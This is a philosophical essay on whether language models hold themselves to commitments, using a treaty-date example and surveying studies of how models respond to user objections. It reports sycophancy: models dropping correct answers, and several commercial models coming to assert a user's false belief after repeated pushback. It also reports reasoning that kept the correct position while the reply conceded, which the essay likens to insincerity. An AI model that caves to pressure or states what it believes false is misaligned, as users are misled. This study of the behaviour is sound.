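In 1494 Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly found lands between them. Suppose a model gives the date as 1492 and adds that the treaty must therefore have come before Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. A user correctly objects that the date was 1494, and the model changes its answer. The user then incorrectly says it was 1498.

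The model might only be matching patterns in text, or it might be norm-sensitive or norm-responsible, in Leighton's terms. These possibilities lead to different expectations.

| | The user rightly says 1494 | The user wrongly says 1498 | A later conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere matching | Changes the date, if that is how such exchanges usually go | Changes it again, for the same reason | Gives whichever date training made likely, perhaps 1492 |
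| Norm-sensitivity | Changes the date and drops the remark about Columbus | Keeps 1494 unless the user has good evidence | May say 1492 again |
| Norm-responsibility | Does the same, and treats 1492 as its own mistake | Keeps 1494 and defends it | Says 1494, and can answer for having said 1492 |

We learn little from the first objection, because a model that changes the date to 1494 may just be agreeing with the user. We learn more from whether it also withdraws the remark about Columbus. Someone who sees what follows from a date will do so, but someone who is only being agreeable may not.

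The second objection separates matching from norm-sensitivity only if the model has learned from people who give way. A system that matched the writing of stubborn historians would keep 1494. The view that models merely match patterns can fit any result unless its defenders say beforehand which patterns those are. The fair comparison is with a specific version of this view, that models have learned to go along with whoever is speaking.

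### What models do when someone objects

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, used Brandom's standard to look for commitment in a single conversation. In November 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It answered that a ban would be disproportionate and regulation would be better, partly because adults should be free to choose and the products can give "genuine comfort".

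Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider, using harsher terms such as "manipulative targeting". The model wrote that such targeting does exploit lonely people, but it kept its conclusion on the grounds that we regulate social media rather than ban it. Muhammad objects that it should also have revised its premise about free choice, since manipulation makes a choice less free. Finally, he told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions worsen mental health. The model wrote that this would conflict with its earlier claim and make a ban easier to defend. But it kept writing "if the data showed" and never wrote that the earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how its view would change but did not change it.

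This is a demanding reading of the last answer. The studies were imaginary, so "if" was the right word. The supposed finding also does not clearly contradict the claim about comfort, since a cigarette can comfort someone and still harm her over the years. Muhammad admits that many people would hedge in the same way, but replies that others can later hold a person to what she said, whereas nothing binds the model. He may be right about this difference, but one short conversation cannot establish it.

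In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small models multiple-choice questions, then objected to both right and wrong answers without giving a reason: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B, one of the models, had at most 96 tokens (short pieces of text) for its reply, it corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers and dropped 8 per cent of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, enough to work through the question, it corrected 43 per cent and dropped 14 per cent.

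Lee gives a formula for the effect on accuracy. If a model gets a share *a* of questions right at first, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and drops a share *k* of its right ones, then its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B, *a* was 0.66, so the longer replies raised its accuracy by about 5.7 percentage points. An objection helps only if *a* is less than c/(c + k), which here is about 0.76. A model that is usually right therefore loses more accuracy if it changes its answers easily.

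Given room to reason, the model changed a wrong answer when challenged about three times as often as a right one. A mere habit of giving way would not produce so large a difference. The model could have just worked the question out again, but we would want a person to do the same when challenged. The result supports only a limited sensitivity to norms, because the model also dropped 11 per cent of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 0.9.

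Another of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80 per cent of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20 per cent of its correct answers. Its concessions were often polite wording rather than a change of answer.

The treaty example also includes a proposed date, which may matter more than the objection. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested the two separately, sometimes telling models that they were wrong and sometimes just giving them an answer. On short factual questions, models tended to adopt the answer they were given, whether it was right or wrong. Telling them they were wrong without giving an answer corrected very few mistakes. Tran also followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Asking further corrected two of them and starting a fresh conversation corrected none, while supplying the correct answer corrected between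 75 and 95 per cent, depending on the wording.

Tran's results seem to conflict with Lee's, but the tasks differed. Lee's models chose from four options and had space to reason, whereas Tran's had to recall a fact and answer briefly. Reasoning can help someone eliminate a bad option, but it usually won't give her a treaty date she doesn't remember. Accepting the user's answer may even be sensible when a model can't supply the fact itself, but accepting it over a fact the model can supply would count against norm-sensitivity.

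Yao and colleagues found that many models do this. When the user suggested a wrong option, for example by replying "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly. Most gave up their firmest answers about as readily as their least firm ones. Qwen2.5 Instruct kept about three quarters of its firmest answers, so post-training does not always produce this result. The models were fairly small, and Yao and colleagues looked only at the letter each one chose, without letting it reason first. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower rates. Models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 per cent after a false counter-claim.

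More capable models also give way if the user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who never backs down and makes a new argument each time. One such user believed that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The table shows how often each of four commercial models came to assert the user's false belief as a general truth in 100 conversations. The figures include the 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the model's first reply did not state the correct position.

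| | Within 5 replies | Within 25 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

The models did better when the user defended a stereotype, but between 20 and 62 per cent still gave in within 25 replies. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, though a person checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.

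Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. Where Tang and colleagues could read this reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the reply left the correction out. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes the same pattern in multiple-choice questions, where the reasoning reached the right option throughout but the stated answer changed.

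We would call this insincerity in a person, and an insincere person still has thoughts. She knows how traffic lights work but says something else to keep the peace. So the finding makes models look like unreliable participants, but it doesn't show that they lack content. It also doesn't show that they have content, because the written reasoning is just more text from the same model. Training may have shaped the reasoning and the replies differently, by rewarding reasoning that reaches correct answers and replies that people like.

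### Whether a correction lasts

Each of these experiments follows a model through one conversation at a time, so none of them tests the last column of the treaty table. Developers now let many models write notes in one conversation and read them in later ones.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested sixteen models with such notes. In the first conversation, a user made a dubious claim, such as that nobody should ever throw belongings away. In the second, the model had access only to its own notes, and the user asked for something related, such as a guide for people with cluttered rooms. Answers relied on the claim in 68 per cent of cases where the model had saved it, compared with 36 per cent where it had not. A user's claim can therefore affect later conversations even when it is dubious.

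In 39 per cent of cases, the saved note also gave a claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) similarly found that when models saved proposals the user had never accepted, they recorded 86 to 100 per cent of them as confirmed.

Brandom thinks conversation requires keeping track of who has committed themselves to what, and these are failures to do so. If I suggest meeting on Friday and you say nothing, we have not agreed to meet. A model that records an agreement in its notes has retained what I suggested but lost track of the fact that it was only a suggestion.

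A claim is also hard to take back. Mao and colleagues had users of one model, MiniMax-M3, withdraw the claim in conversation before the second conversation began. With one of the two programs they tested, this reduced the share of answers that relied on the claim only from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent. Asking the model to correct the note itself reduced it to 30.3 per cent. Between people, saying "I was wrong about that" is normally enough, because the listener revises whatever she had concluded from the claim.

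Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, gives one reason why later corrections fail. Suppose a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, and a model wrongly calculates that the pens cost $27 and saves a note with a total of $55. If the note contains only the total, the model can't recalculate it when a user later says that the cost of the pens was wrong. Four of the eight models that Kwon tested confidently repeated the wrong total, and the other four declined to answer. If the note also lists the items and prices, a model can reach the correct total of $46. A speaker needs some access to her grounds for a claim to answer for it later.

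People have this difficulty too. Someone who remembers that a treaty dates from 1492, but not where she read it, can't tell whether to doubt the date when she learns that one of her books is unreliable. So poor notes are not a sign that models are incapable of commitment, but they do mean that adding memory to a model does not by itself turn norm-sensitivity into norm-responsibility.

### A standard that does not depend on approval

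A model that gives in to a mistaken user follows her approval rather than the truth, whereas Hutto and Myin require claims to be held to a standard independent of the speakers. Mathematics has an unusually clear standard of this kind. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, and it rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, regardless of how eminent the author is or how many people believe the proof.

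When models do mathematics in ordinary prose, a user's opinion can change their answers. Mao and colleagues cite work on theorem proving in which models reasoned correctly and then changed the final answer to match the user's. If a user insists that a false statement is true, the model can agree with her, but it cannot get a proof checker to accept a proof of it.

The checker still depends on people in some ways. It establishes that the proof supports the statement as written, but someone has to decide whether that statement is the intended theorem. Hutto and colleagues would add that the computer checks proofs only because mathematicians use it to do so, just as a circuit computes "and" only because of how people use its voltages. This practice makes the computer a proof checker, but the mathematicians' opinions don't then decide whether it accepts a given proof. The mathematicians are like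 the villagers who agree to let someone with a lamp settle whether the bird is an owl.

This answers one worry about language models, that the only standard available to them is what people say or like. But a model's work can be measured by a standard without the model holding itself to it, just as an inspector can measure bolts that aren't trying to be the right length. How the model responds to the checker is better evidence of whether it holds itself to the standard. Suppose it tells a user that a proof works, she doubts it, and it runs the checker again instead of apologising. If the checker then finds a fault and the model withdraws the result, along with two others that relied on it, the model would be treating the checker's verdict as deciding what it may claim.

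Few subjects have anything like a proof checker. To check the date of a treaty or a claim about foxes, a model must find the document in an archive or look at a fox, and then give what it finds more weight than what the user wants to hear.

### What would show commitment

A better test than asking "Are you sure?" once would check whether a model keeps track of what depends on its claims. Researchers could ask it to write a timeline of Spanish exploration in which the date of the treaty affects several other entries. They would then object to the date, sometimes with a good reason and sometimes with a bad one, but always with the same politeness and insistence. A committed speaker would change the date only for the good reason. She would also correct the entries that depended on it without being prompted, and tell any colleague who already had the timeline.

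The researchers should test the model again a week later, in a new conversation, without mentioning the mistake. They could also have another user make the model's original mistake. The two-year-olds who corrected puppets seemed to think that the standard applied to everyone, and a model that held others as well as itself to the corrected date would show something similar.

A young child would fail most of this test. She may forget the correction within hours, and she could not say what else depends on it. If radical enactivists accept that she can still say something false about a fox, they can't require a model to pass the whole test before its words count as claims. The response to good and bad reasons matters most for them, because it distinguishes responding to the facts from responding to another person's disapproval. On that part, the models in these experiments do better when they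 can reason or check, and worse when someone presses them for long enough.

Sambrotta could accept a perfect score and still deny that the model had asserted anything, since he thinks behaviour cannot establish participation in a practice. He would then need to say what the child has that the model lacks. Part of his answer would be that other people hold her to what she says. But that is a fact about how we treat her, and we could decide to hold models to what they say too. For now we hold someone else responsible, as when a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay for what its chatbot had said about refunds.
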